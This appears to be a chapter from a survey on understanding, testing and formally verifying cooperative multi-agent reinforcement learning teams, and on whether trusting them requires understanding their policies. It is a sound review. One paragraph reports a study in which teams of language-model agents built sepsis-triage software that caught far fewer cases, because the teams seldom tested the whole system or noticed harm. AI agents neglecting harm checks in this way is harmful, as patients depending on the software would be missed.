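The simplest way to summarise a team's behaviour is to count how often each agent chooses each action. *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tracks these counts, along with how random each agent's policy is and how fast it changes. In a simulated warehouse, successful policy gradient agents relied heavily on one action that Q-learning agents had not learned to exploit. Khlifi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the Q-learning agents failed, but heavy use of the action could also be a result of success. Their formula passes the counts through a softmax, which greatly exaggerates differences. If an agent had only two actions and used one 60 times and the other 50 times, the formula would give the first a share of over 99.99%.

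Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise tasks instead of single actions. Their method works as follows:

1. Run one episode and record each agent's states, actions and rewards.
2. Use the rewards and changes of state to list the tasks each agent completed, in order.
3. Draw one node for each task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow between consecutive tasks on any agent's list.
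4. Delete every arrow that a longer path makes redundant.

If robot 1 puts out a fire and robot 2 clears some rubble before they rescue a victim together, the diagram has arrows from the fire and the rubble to the rescue, but none between the fire and the rubble. It doesn't show which of the first two tasks came first because the robots act without a shared clock.

Boggess and colleagues prove that every path in the diagram keeps each agent's tasks in the order it completed them, and that each agent's full list of completed tasks appears on some path. The diagram is therefore an accurate record of the episode. The proof doesn't extend to the policy, which may produce a different diagram in another episode. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents and seven tasks, each of 100 episodes produced a different diagram.

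Boggess and colleagues suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, for predicting future behaviour, but in this case all the diagrams were equally frequent. They note that the diagrams had only six different arrow counts, but two plans with the same count can still give the tasks to different agents.

The diagrams are much smaller than the alternative tested, a separate policy graph for each agent. A policy graph has a node for each type of situation and arrows for moves between situations. In the search-and-rescue task, the policy graphs had 534 nodes in total, while a diagram had eight. But the graphs covered all 100 episodes and each diagram covered only one, so the comparison overstates the gain in clarity.

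### Answering questions about the team

Boggess and colleagues also use the diagrams to answer three kinds of question:

- **"When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?"** The method describes each node by a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether task A is complete. An algorithm for simplifying logical formulas, called Quine–McCluskey, then finds a minimal formula that separates the nodes where agents 2 and 4 complete C from the other nodes. A template turns the formula into a sentence, for instance that A must be complete and B may need to be. "May" marks tasks whose order relative to C is unknown.
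- **"Why don't they do C when only A is complete?"** The method compares this situation with the nodes where they did complete C, and reports which facts are missing.
- **"What do the agents do after C?"** Tasks with an arrow directly from C are certain to follow, and tasks with no fixed order relative to C may follow.

The evidence doesn't justify the word "must", because the method only finds regularities in the sampled episodes. If the robots always put out the fire before rescuing the victim because the fire is nearer, the method could report that the fire must be out first. An operator might then wrongly expect the robots to abandon the victim if they can't put the fire out. Testers could check what the robots do by running episodes with a fire they can't put out.

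Answers can also become too long to use. In a warehouse environment with four agents and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones. In the other three environments, answers had 11 to 24 conditions, compared with 20 to 104 for a method that merged separate explanations of each agent.

Two user studies tested whether people could use these explanations. In the first, 20 participants answered six questions with the new summaries and six with the policy graphs, averaging 4.25 correct answers with the summaries and 3.1 with the graphs. Their ratings mostly did not reflect this improvement. They rated the summaries as more complete, but the other six ratings, including understanding and trustworthiness, did not differ significantly.

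In the second study, 21 participants answered two questions of each kind with each method. They did significantly better with the new explanations on all three kinds, with effect sizes of 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations, and rated them higher on all seven measures. For "why not" questions, they saw an explanation of one failure, then predicted what would happen on another map. Testing predictions this way gives better evidence than asking people whether an explanation seems clear.

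But the comparison method gave no "may" conditions and little information about how agents depended on each other. The study shows that this information helps, but not that it would be enough for an operator in a real emergency. The participants were mostly young adults recruited through university mailing lists, and the scenario had only four agents and four tasks. Neither study tested predictions of how agents would behave with unfamiliar partners.

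### Extracting a simpler policy

Policy extraction trains a readable model to imitate the network. Researchers usually let a decision tree act, record the actions the network would have taken in the situations the tree reaches, and retrain the tree on those actions. MAVIPER, a method from 2022, extends this approach to teams. Poupart and colleagues warn that extraction takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale to complex models.

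When decision trees replace the agents' policies, researchers have to measure the loss of performance for the whole team, because small errors add up. If the trees match eight agents' actions 99% of the time, about eight actions in a 100-step episode will differ from the ones the agents would have taken. Most of these may be harmless, but one could cause a collision. A tree whose only input is the current observation also can't reproduce a policy that uses memory.

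If the trees replace the networks, they completely describe the new team, but if the networks still choose the actions, the trees explain them only where the two agree. Even if a tree and a network agreed on every recorded action, they might act differently in new situations or use different information.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes the network compute named quantities, called concepts, and then choose its action based on them. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues tested this in a game of tag in which a team of robots defends a location against attackers with fixed strategies (*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The concepts were the distance and direction of each attacker, whether it was within tagging range, which attacker to pursue, and the attackers' overall strategy.

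During training, the simulator supplies the correct values, and the network pays a penalty for predicting them wrongly. "Hard" models pass only the concepts to the action layers. "Soft" models use fewer concepts, leaving out distance and direction, but have an extra channel for other information. The table shows how often the defenders won:

| Setting | Ordinary network | Hard model | Soft model |
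|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 51% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 55% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 32% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Real robots, with concepts corrected at every step | – | 95% | 0% |

In simulation, the hard model did far better than the ordinary network. Part of the gain probably came from the labels, which the ordinary network didn't receive. For example, the label for which attacker to pursue already contains some strategy, because it follows a rule the researchers wrote, which is to choose the nearest attacker and stay with it until someone tags it. Each simulation result also comes from only two training runs.

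There is good evidence that the concepts affect behaviour as their names suggest. When Zabounidis and colleagues forced the "within range" concept to be true, the robots became much more likely to attempt a tag. When they set the attackers' strategy to "left", the defenders moved left. These tests are activation interventions, but they are easier to interpret than most because the network's designers already know what each value should mean.

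However, the concepts that read most like an explanation contributed little to the win rate. A hard model with only distance and direction won 80% of the two-against-two games in simulation, almost as many as the full model. Without these two concepts, the win rate fell to 23%. An operator who read "the attackers are going left" would learn something true about the policy, but not much about why it wins. The layers that turn concepts into actions are also an ordinary neural network, so the operator can't see how the policy weighs the concepts.

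In the new conditions of real robots, the hard model's win rate fell to 25%, and it mispredicted the attackers' strategy about half the time. When the researchers supplied the correct concepts, it won 95% of games, so most of the problem was in how the network interpreted its surroundings, not in how it chose actions. The researchers couldn't have made this diagnosis with an ordinary network. However, the ordinary network won more real games than either concept model did without supplied concepts. It had learned to drive in circles while constantly tagging, whatever its opponents did.

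### Concepts without labels

Labels are hard to get for most tasks, so Sun and colleagues developed escaping local views (ELV), a method in which each agent learns 16 concepts without labels. An agent's action values are a linear function of its weighted concepts. After training, the researchers name a concept after the part of the observation it helps most to reconstruct, such as "enemy 3" or "teammate 1".

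They then forced single concepts to be present or absent on a StarCraft map where the unaltered team won all its games. Forcing "enemy 3" or "self-state" to be absent reduced the win rate to zero. The two teammate concepts had much smaller effects, with win rates of 80–90%, but each setting was run for only ten episodes, so these rates reflect one or two losses.

The policy clearly depends on some of these concepts, but the test doesn't show that they are named correctly, because forcing an unusual value into almost any important part of a network could make the team lose. A stricter test would check whether removing the "enemy 3" concept changes how the agents respond to that enemy but not to others. Sun and colleagues show that one concept's activity roughly follows the distance to its assigned enemy and drops when that enemy dies, but they plot this for only one episode.

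ELV outperformed QMIX on several difficult StarCraft maps and won over 90% of games on one of the hardest, but these gains may not come from its readable concepts. ELV also includes a bonus for exploration, and removing the bonus sharply reduced its performance on that map. As the equations are written, each agent's values also depend on its teammates' concepts, so the agents have to exchange information while acting, which QMIX agents can't do.

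### Readable mixing networks

Two other methods put the readable part in the mixing network. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call theirs CMQ. It computes the team value as

Q_tot = Σₖ αₖ · [pₖ · Qₖ⁺ + (1 − pₖ) · Qₖ⁻] + f(s)

Here pₖ is the probability that concept k is active, Qₖ⁺ and Qₖ⁻ are two combinations of the agents' values, αₖ is the concept's weight, and f(s) depends only on the state.

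Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, introduce QCoFr, which uses continued fractions to represent interactions between agents. If u and v are two weighted sums of the agents' values, a fraction with two levels is

1/(u + 1/v) = v/(1 + uv) ≈ v − uv², when u and v are small

The second term multiplies different agents' values together, so its coefficients show which groups of agents matter jointly. The number of weights grows linearly with the number of agents, whereas a separate term for every possible group would require exponentially many.

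Both papers report scores mainly as learning curves from five training runs. CMQ's average win rate on the hardest StarCraft maps was nearly 20% above that of earlier methods, though it wasn't the best on every map. QCoFr beat nine other methods on almost all the StarCraft maps tested. Its interaction terms seem to contribute to this gain, because deeper versions did better up to a point that varied by map. They don't explain all of it, because even the shallowest version beat QMIX, and QCoFr also has a separate module that extracts information from the agents' hidden states.

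Both methods are limited as explanations of behaviour because the agents don't use the mixing network when they act. Each agent still has an ordinary recurrent network and takes its own highest-valued action, in line with the individual-global-max condition. Editing a CMQ concept in a trained team would therefore change the estimated team value but not any agent's action. Ge and colleagues describe such interventions but report no results from them. Their training loss has no term that ties a concept to a human meaning.

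The evidence that the readings make sense is mostly pictures from single episodes. In one StarCraft frame, QCoFr scores two pairs of agents attacking the same enemy at 3.9 and 3.3, and a badly damaged agent retreating at 0.6. This looks reasonable, but someone chose the frame and interpreted it afterwards. The scores also depend on the scale of each agent's values, which is arbitrary because the mixing network can offset a rescaling, as in QMIX.

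### Readable design or explanation after training

Poupart and colleagues argue for interpreting ordinary networks after training. Their methods work on existing teams and don't restrict what a team can learn. They argue that networks designed to be readable are often too rigid for large systems, reduce performance and fail to capture behaviour that emerges from many agents interacting. Sun and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that explanations produced after training are approximations, can take a lot of resources to produce and may be wrong. Poupart and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that such explanations often have limited predictive power and that there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with.

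All four readable designs matched or beat ordinary networks on most of the simulated tasks, so these results don't support the claim that readable designs must perform worse. But the tasks were small, and several of the methods had extra labels, information or training bonuses. We also can't assume that the results would hold for much larger networks.

The case for readable design depends on where the readable part is. In the hard model of Zabounidis and colleagues, information has to pass through the concepts to affect an action, which is an advantage over an explanation added later. CMQ and QCoFr don't have this advantage. Even a hard bottleneck can leak, because a network can encode unrelated information in small differences in a concept's value.

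Designers also have to choose the labelled concepts in advance. This is a particular problem for teams, because conventions such as the colour codes in Hanabi are hard to guess. A team with a strict bottleneck would either fail to learn such a convention or encode it in the values of other concepts. Methods that examine an unrestricted network might find such a convention.

Fewer methods can explain a team that is already in use. Its operators could train a readable replacement, but the new team might adopt different conventions, and then its concepts wouldn't explain what the old team does.

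## Testing and verifying a team before deployment

Operators can establish some things about a team without knowing what its networks compute. They can run it many times and count failures, search for situations where it fails, or prove that it stays within certain limits. The results hold for a particular team under particular conditions, and often stop applying when someone changes the team.

### What a clean test record establishes

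Suppose a team fails in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The chance of n episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 failure-free episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure per 1,000 episodes. A team with this record could still fail about ten times in its next 10,000 episodes. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about one in 630. Testers would need three million failure-free episodes to lower it to one in a million.

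The calculation works for any policy, even one we can't interpret, but the test episodes must be a fair sample of the episodes the team will face in use. The bound no longer applies if the operator changes the task or replaces a partner, as the clash between separately trained doorway robots showed. Nor does it apply if the team grows, because a fourth robot can create queues and blockages that never occurred with three.

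The number of possible teams also grows quickly with team size. If a team has five positions and its operator keeps ten trained versions of the agent for each, there are 100,000 possible teams. Testing each team for 3,000 episodes would take 300 million episodes. For 95% confidence that all 100,000 bounds hold at once, the operator would need about 14,500 failure-free episodes from each team. A sixth position would multiply the number of teams by ten.

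Drawing a random mix of agents for each episode requires less testing, but 3,000 episodes without a failure would only bound the average failure rate across all the teams. If one of the 100,000 teams always failed, the test would have about a 3% chance of including it.

### Searching for coordination failures

Random testing spends most of its episodes on situations the team handles well. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) look for starting states more likely to lead to failure, which they define as the team's total reward falling below a threshold. In a coordination failure, each agent takes the action it values most, but the team fails because those actions are incompatible. A team can also fail because one agent can't do its own job, which is not a coordination failure.

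Their method, DisQ (disagreeing Q-values), applies to agents trained by deep Q-learning on a shared reward. Each agent's highest Q-value is then a prediction of the same team return. The method adds up the disagreements between all pairs of agents in the starting state s:

D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ|

Testers run the episode only if D(s) exceeds a threshold, which they set so that about one in ten random starting states qualifies. The check takes one pass through each network and no simulation.

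Gross and colleagues combined DisQ with two ways of proposing starting states. One samples them at random. The other is a genetic algorithm, which takes the two starting states with the lowest rewards so far, mixes their features and makes small random changes. Each method could consider 1,000 starting states, and the researchers repeated every test 25 times. They set the failure threshold at about the lowest 5% of rewards under random testing. The table shows how many of the episodes that each method ran were failures:

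| Task and training | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker–listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple spread, 2 agents, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple spread, 3 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate networks | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

DisQ helped in most, but not all, of the configurations tested. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a game in which two agents fend off zombies, the starting positions hardly affect the outcome, so no method could gain much by searching over them. DisQ mainly reduces the number of episodes needed to find failures, rather than increasing the total found. In the speaker–listener task, the genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while the genetic search alone found 2,691 in 25,000.

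These counts compare search methods and don't measure how reliable the teams are. About 5% of random episodes count as failures by definition, however good the team is. The reward threshold also can't separate coordination failures from individual ones. In simple spread, two separately trained agents collided in 47.6% of the failed episodes and 21.7% of the others, so over half the failures didn't involve a collision.

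Disagreement between Q-values is also an imperfect warning sign. With separate networks in two-agent simple spread, it stayed below the threshold throughout 18% of failed episodes. The share rose to 74% with a shared network, and in Knight Wizard Zombies it was 63% or 85%, depending on the training. Agents can also disagree when both predictions are accurate. In the speaker–listener task, for example, only the speaker knows the goal, so the two agents may predict different returns. The method wouldn't suit VDN, whose values can't be compared between agents. Gross and colleagues also rule out PPO, because its policies output action probabilities rather than estimates of return.

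A search that finds no failures gives no bound on the failure rate, because the 3/n formula requires a fair sample and a search is designed to pick unusual cases. Finding a failure is more useful, because designers can replay it from its starting state and investigate.

### Disturbances and recovery

A team that does well in an undisturbed simulator may still fail when its sensors are noisy or a motor malfunctions. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this problem discussed here, measures both robustness and resilience. Robustness is the team's expected return while a disturbance continues. Resilience is its expected return when it starts from the state the disturbance left it in, with no further disturbance. For example, a power grid is robust if it keeps running through voltage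 fluctuations and resilient if it restarts well after a blackout.

The study comprised 82,620 experiments, far more than the noise tests in two particle tasks described earlier. Li and colleagues trained teams with 34 configurations on 18 tasks, using five random seeds. The tasks simulate robot hands, quadrotors, traffic signals and power grids. They evaluated each team without disturbance and then under 13 disturbances, each tested for both robustness and resilience, which made 27 conditions in total. The disturbances affect what agents observe, what they do or how the environment behaves, and they target either a single agent or the whole team.

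Teams that scored well without disturbances also tended to cope with mild ones, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Robustness to one category of disturbance (observation, action or environment) poorly predicted robustness to another, and correlations between categories were significantly lower than those within a category. Results for disturbances to every agent also poorly predicted results for a disturbance to one agent.

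Li and colleagues conclude that robustness "can not generalize" across these categories, which is too strong because a lower correlation can still be above zero. But they are right that testers should try each kind of disturbance separately, on individual agents as well as on the whole team.

A large disturbance to one agent can make a team fail even if the team withstands small disturbances to every agent. Li and colleagues cite an earlier training method with this weakness. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) ran tests across 22 environments and found that small disturbances to agents' inputs can stop a team from cooperating.

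Training choices also affect robustness and resilience. Parameter sharing often reduced both, perhaps because agents that share a policy also share its weaknesses. By choosing the best configuration for each task, Li and colleagues improved robustness by an average of 35% and resilience by 60%. However, they chose both the configurations and the saved networks using the same kinds of measurement they then reported, so the gains may be smaller for disturbances that were not used in the selection.

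### What formal verification proves

Testing covers only some of the cases that could arise, whereas formal verification tries to prove a statement about all of them. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish checking single decisions from checking behaviour over time.

To check a single decision, a verifier needs the network, a set of possible inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. For a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, the inputs could be every sensor reading within a margin of error, and the forbidden output could be "move forward". An exact verifier either proves that no input in the set leads to the forbidden output or finds one that does. The problem is NP-hard, and the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The proof covers only that decision, so the robot may pass the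 check and still steer into a position where every available action causes a collision.

Model checking can cover whole episodes. It requires:

- the trained policies;
- a model of the environment, with a finite set of states and the probability of every transition;
- the starting states;
- a precisely stated property, such as "the probability of ever colliding is at most 1%".

Once the policies are fixed, the team and its environment form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Let P(s, s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′, and x(s) the probability of an eventual collision from s. Then x(s) is 1 if s is itself a collision and 0 if no collision can follow from s. Otherwise,

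x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

where the sum covers every possible next state. The model checker solves these equations for all reachable states, so it takes account of events too rare to appear in a test. The guarantee applies to the model, however, so it could be wrong about the real team if the model leaves out something important, such as wind.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. One drone on a 20-by-20 grid has 400 possible positions. Three drones have 64 million combinations of positions, five have about 10¹³ and seven have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. A full model must also track velocities, messages and anything the agents remember. Many of these combinations can never occur, which leaves fewer to check. In one drone task with two agents, only about 160,000 of roughly 8.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations were reachable.

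### The largest team verified so far

That drone task comes from *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026). Its seven-drone team appears to be the largest cooperative team trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning that anyone has verified, although the guarantee is indirect. The drones have up to 200 steps to capture three stationary targets, and at each step they can send each other one of 128 messages.

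Farooq and Iqbal trained the drones with a recurrent version of MAPPO. They then trained a decision tree to imitate each network and checked the trees instead of the networks. In the five-drone team, each tree had about 1,800 decision points and chose the same action as its network 97.9% of the time.

They report a joint check only for the three-drone team. For larger teams, they checked each pair of drones separately and represented the other drones by their typical behaviour in 1,000 simulated episodes. They then added up the results, using the fact that

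P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

where the sum covers every pair.

| Drones | Pairs | Total run time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 3 hours 46 minutes |

For five drones, the trees met 16 of the 18 required properties, including all five safety limits. The estimated collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. For seven drones, the pairwise sum was 0.41%, close to the 0.38% that Farooq and Iqbal found by simulation.

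These results don't prove that the trained team is safe, for several reasons. One is that the trees differ from the networks. In the worst case, a disagreement rate of 2.1% over 200 steps could add 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the collision probability. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is useless, because a probability can't exceed 1. Their case for the safety of the networks themselves therefore rests on testing, in which the collision rate was 0.2% over 10,000 simulated episodes.

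The pairwise estimates could also be wrong. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, which could add up to 1.68 points over 21 pairs. That alone would exceed the 1% limit, although they describe the resulting total as well below it. With ten drones, even accurate estimates of 0.03% for each of 45 pairs would add up to 1.35%, so the method couldn't certify the team. The results also assume that the drones start at random positions, as they did in training.

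Other studies don't clearly extend the record. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, scaled a pairwise method to ten agents, but those agents had learned by imitating an existing collision-avoidance algorithm. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, reports a method that scales better than checking one large model built in the obvious way, but it is for agents that take turns, and most of the teams discussed so far act simultaneously.

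### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy's action depends on its hidden state, so a verifier has to know which hidden states can occur. If the verifier includes impossible ones, it will report failures that could never happen. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that computing the exact share of hidden states that lead to a forbidden action is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

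They therefore estimate the violation rate. During training, they record which hidden states occur in each situation and train a classifier to recognise plausible ones. They then sample hidden states at random, discard those the classifier rejects and count how often the rest lead to a forbidden action. For a single agent on a 4-by-4 grid, the estimated rate was about 1.4% with the classifier and 23.9% without it.

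Another test used a team of two agents that must push a box together. The forbidden behaviour was failing to push when standing in front of the box. The estimated violation rate was 1.18% (±1.76 percentage points) on a 10-by-10 grid and 1.73% (±2.12 percentage points) on a 20-by-20 grid, at 99% confidence. Since the margins of error are larger than the estimates, the true rates could be close to zero or more than twice the estimates. The rates also measure the share of plausible hidden states that produce the forbidden behaviour, which may differ from how often the team would fail in use.

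Measuring rare failures this way takes many samples because the sampling margin of error, ε, must be small, and the number of samples grows as 1/ε². In one of Marzari and Marchesini's examples, a margin of 2 percentage points requires about 10,000 samples, while a margin of 0.01 percentage points would require about 400 million.

### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each proposed action while the team is running and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation. The policy can remain opaque, because the shield's guarantee comes from its own model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete tasks. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that traditional methods for building shields often fail beyond about 10,000 states. Two drones on a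 20-by-20 grid already have 160,000 combinations of positions. The paper's method divides a shield into parts and scales to problems about a hundred times larger than centralised methods can handle.

In a team, one central shield can check every joint action, but it needs to know what all the agents intend to do. Agents that can't communicate need a shield each. In the doorway game, the only unsafe joint action is for both robots to go, but there is no neutral way to divide this rule between them:

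| Rule for the separate shields | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Allow an action if it is safe for at least one choice by the partner | Both robots may go, and collide |
| Allow an action only if it is safe for every choice by the partner | Both robots always wait |
| Let A go, and make B wait | The robots never collide, and A can pass |

The last rule works because the designer has chosen a convention. If the team had learned the opposite convention, the shield would stop B while A waited, as it had learned to, and neither would get through. Designers therefore need to test the shielded team as a new team. In the 2025 paper on dividing shields, shields kept agents safe during training but didn't as easily ensure that they reached their goal.

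*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses how naively splitting a central shield can lose the information needed for coordination. One earlier solution puts the agents in an order and lets each rely only on guarantees from those before it. In the 2026 paper, the agents instead learn to choose among sets of guarantees that have already passed a safety check.

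### Why separate audits don't certify a team

A team can fail even when every agent passes its own audit, so auditing agents one at a time is not enough, although the work grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Suppose an inspector requires each robot to enter a doorway on no more than half of all time steps, and never when something is already there. Robot A tries to enter on even steps and robot B on odd steps. Both pass, and they never collide. The operator then replaces B with a robot that also tries to enter on even steps. The new robot passes the same audit, but it and A enter the empty doorway at the same moment and collide.

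How often each robot goes isn't enough to predict how often both go on the same step. If each goes half the time, the probability that they both do on a given step could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. A more detailed audit could record which steps each robot goes on, but someone would still have to compare the records.

Marzari and Marchesini's method for teams checks each agent separately and reports the violation rate of the worst one. This makes sense for the box-pushing task, where each agent clearly ought to push. Even there, if two agents each fail to push 1.5% of the time, at least one of them could be failing up to 3% of the time. It is an open question when separate checks guarantee a team's safety, according to the survey by Marzari and colleagues.

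Checking every pair of robots isn't always enough to show that a team is safe. If a bridge can hold two robots but not three, every pair can cross safely, but a team of three can still make it collapse. Farooq and Iqbal's pairwise sum is valid for collisions because every collision involves at least one pair of drones.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents, not policies trained together by multi-agent reinforcement learning, so its evidence applies here only by analogy. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, built software to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. With one model, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. With another model, the difference was about 1 point. On a second task, building a news recommender,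 the model with the 59-point gap had the smallest gap of the five tested. Tests of single agents were therefore a poor guide to how teams would behave. In the sepsis task, most of the gap was statistically associated with teams being less likely to test the whole system, notice harm and try to fix it. This explanation had weaker support in the second task. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, but appointing a safety lead and sharing a written safety specification usually did. The study covered only Anthropic's models.

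Auditing each member separately can certify a team if the individual guarantees together imply the guarantee the team needs. If each robot provably stays in its own zone whatever the others do, and the zones don't overlap, the robots can't collide. An operator could then replace one robot and audit only the replacement. Separate zones don't work for the doorway, because both robots need to use the same space. Their guarantees have to specify which robot may use it and when.

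## Whether trust requires understanding the policy

People can have good reason to trust a team of agents without knowing how its networks choose actions, as long as the team stays the same and works in conditions like those it was tested in. When partners or conditions change, people often also need to know something about what the policy depends on, though not necessarily its whole algorithm.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

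Trust is an attitude. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) uses Lee and See's definition, in which someone who trusts an agent expects it to help achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trustworthiness is a property of the team, which deserves trust to the extent that it behaves well when people depend on it. Reliance is a behavior, such as walking across a warehouse floor without watching the robots. A worker may rely on robots she distrusts because her job requires it. Some philosophers think trust also involves an "extra factor", and Durán surveys the dispute over whether AI systems can be trusted in that sense.

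Over-trust is trusting a team more than its abilities justify, and under-trust is trusting it less. Siu and colleagues use "calibration" for the match between trust and ability, and "trust resolution" for whether people trust a system in the same range of situations that it can handle. Suppose a team succeeds in 99.9% of episodes with its training partners but 50% with new partners. If one episode in ten involves a new partner, the team succeeds in about 95% overall. A manager who always expects 95% is right on average, but trusts the team slightly too little with familiar partners and far too much with new ones.

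### The argument from opacity

The case for requiring some understanding has four premises:

1. Warranted trust in a team needs grounds to expect good behaviour in the conditions where people will use it.
2. Test results provide such grounds only for conditions like those tested.
3. Extending the results to other conditions requires knowing what the policy depends on.
4. For most cooperative learned policies, nobody knows this.

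Trust in most of these teams is therefore unwarranted outside conditions like those tested, though trust in an opaque team may still be warranted within them. Trusting a team outside those conditions requires only modest knowledge of its policy. For example, if the doorway robots have a camera, we would know whether a broken camera matters if we knew whether they use it to decide who goes.

### Human teams are opaque too

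We trust surgical teams and flight crews without knowing what happens in their brains. If trust were justified only when we understood the mechanism behind someone's behavior, we would rarely be justified in trusting other people.

This is a good objection to demanding a full explanation, but the first premise requires only grounds for trust, and we often have grounds for trusting people that we lack for learned teams. A new nurse has usually been trained much like the last one, can say which procedure she follows, and can ask when she is unsure. Even if people misreport their reasons, announcing a plan helps others coordinate with them. Siu and colleagues note that human Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards. Agents from separate training runs usually can't do either, and may have learned opposite conventions from the same method. One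 learned team's good record is therefore weaker evidence about the next team than a human team's record would be.

### Restricting the conditions of use

If test results hold only for conditions like those tested, an operator can try to keep the team in those conditions. A warehouse operator, for example, can keep people out of the robots' area, limit the robots' speed and freeze the networks' weights. Recital 73 of the European Union's AI Act recommends, where appropriate, built-in operational constraints that a system can't override.

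For a fixed team, this largely answers the argument, but the operator has to know which conditions to hold constant. If the robots depend on a painted line that nobody considered important, repainting the floor could take them outside the tested conditions without anyone noticing. An operator who doesn't know what the policy depends on can still retest after every change, but this takes more work and misses any change the operator doesn't notice.

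The agents also create some of the conditions they work in. When one robot breaks down, the others may face a traffic pattern that never occurred in testing, even in the same building with the same software. The operator therefore needs a safe way to stop the team as well as limits on where it works.

### Reliability without explanation

The most developed case against the third premise comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, call a process opaque to a person who can't access and check all the steps that justify its result. Many simulations are opaque to everyone because they have too many steps for anyone to check. A trained network is opaque in much the same way. An engineer can print every weight but can't follow all the calculations that lead to an action.

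Durán and Formanek argue that we can still be justified in believing the results. They start from process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and we can expect this without knowing how the machine works. Under their version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Researchers should also have reasons to think their methods of checking reliability are sound, which standard process reliabilism does not require.

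In a later chapter, Durán extends the approach from simulations to algorithms more broadly, as an alternative to justifying trust by revealing internal mechanisms. The four sources of reliability from the 2018 paper have rough counterparts for a cooperative team:

| Source of reliability | In a simulation | In a cooperative team |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The code solves its equations correctly, and the results match measurements. | Proofs about the policies, and tests of the team where it will work. |
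| Robustness analysis | Models built in different ways agree. | Separate training runs produce compatible behaviour. |
| History of successes and failures | The techniques have a known record. | Similar teams have a record in use. |
| Expert knowledge | Experts judge the assumptions and the plausible range of results. | Experts judge whether the team's behaviour makes sense. |

These sources can justify trust in a team whose policy nobody understands. But robustness analysis would also reveal a weakness in many teams. In Hanabi, ordinary self-play teams score highly across training runs, but the conventions behind those scores change from run to run.

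It is harder to determine how far reliability extends. Durán and Formanek write that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in "a similar situation", all else being equal. Swapping robots between two doorway teams with perfect scores can cause a collision, even though the change seems small. To judge whether two situations are similar in the relevant sense, we need to know what the policy responds to and which conventions it follows, which is the knowledge the third premise requires.

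A reliabilist can reply that testers should try the new pairing instead of studying the networks. This works whenever the testers can list the possible changes and test each one, so the third premise is too strong. To extend test results to new conditions, testers need to know what the policy depends on, run more tests, or have a proof that covers those conditions. The argument remains strong where there are too many possible changes to test and testers have no such proof.

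### Whether understanding would help

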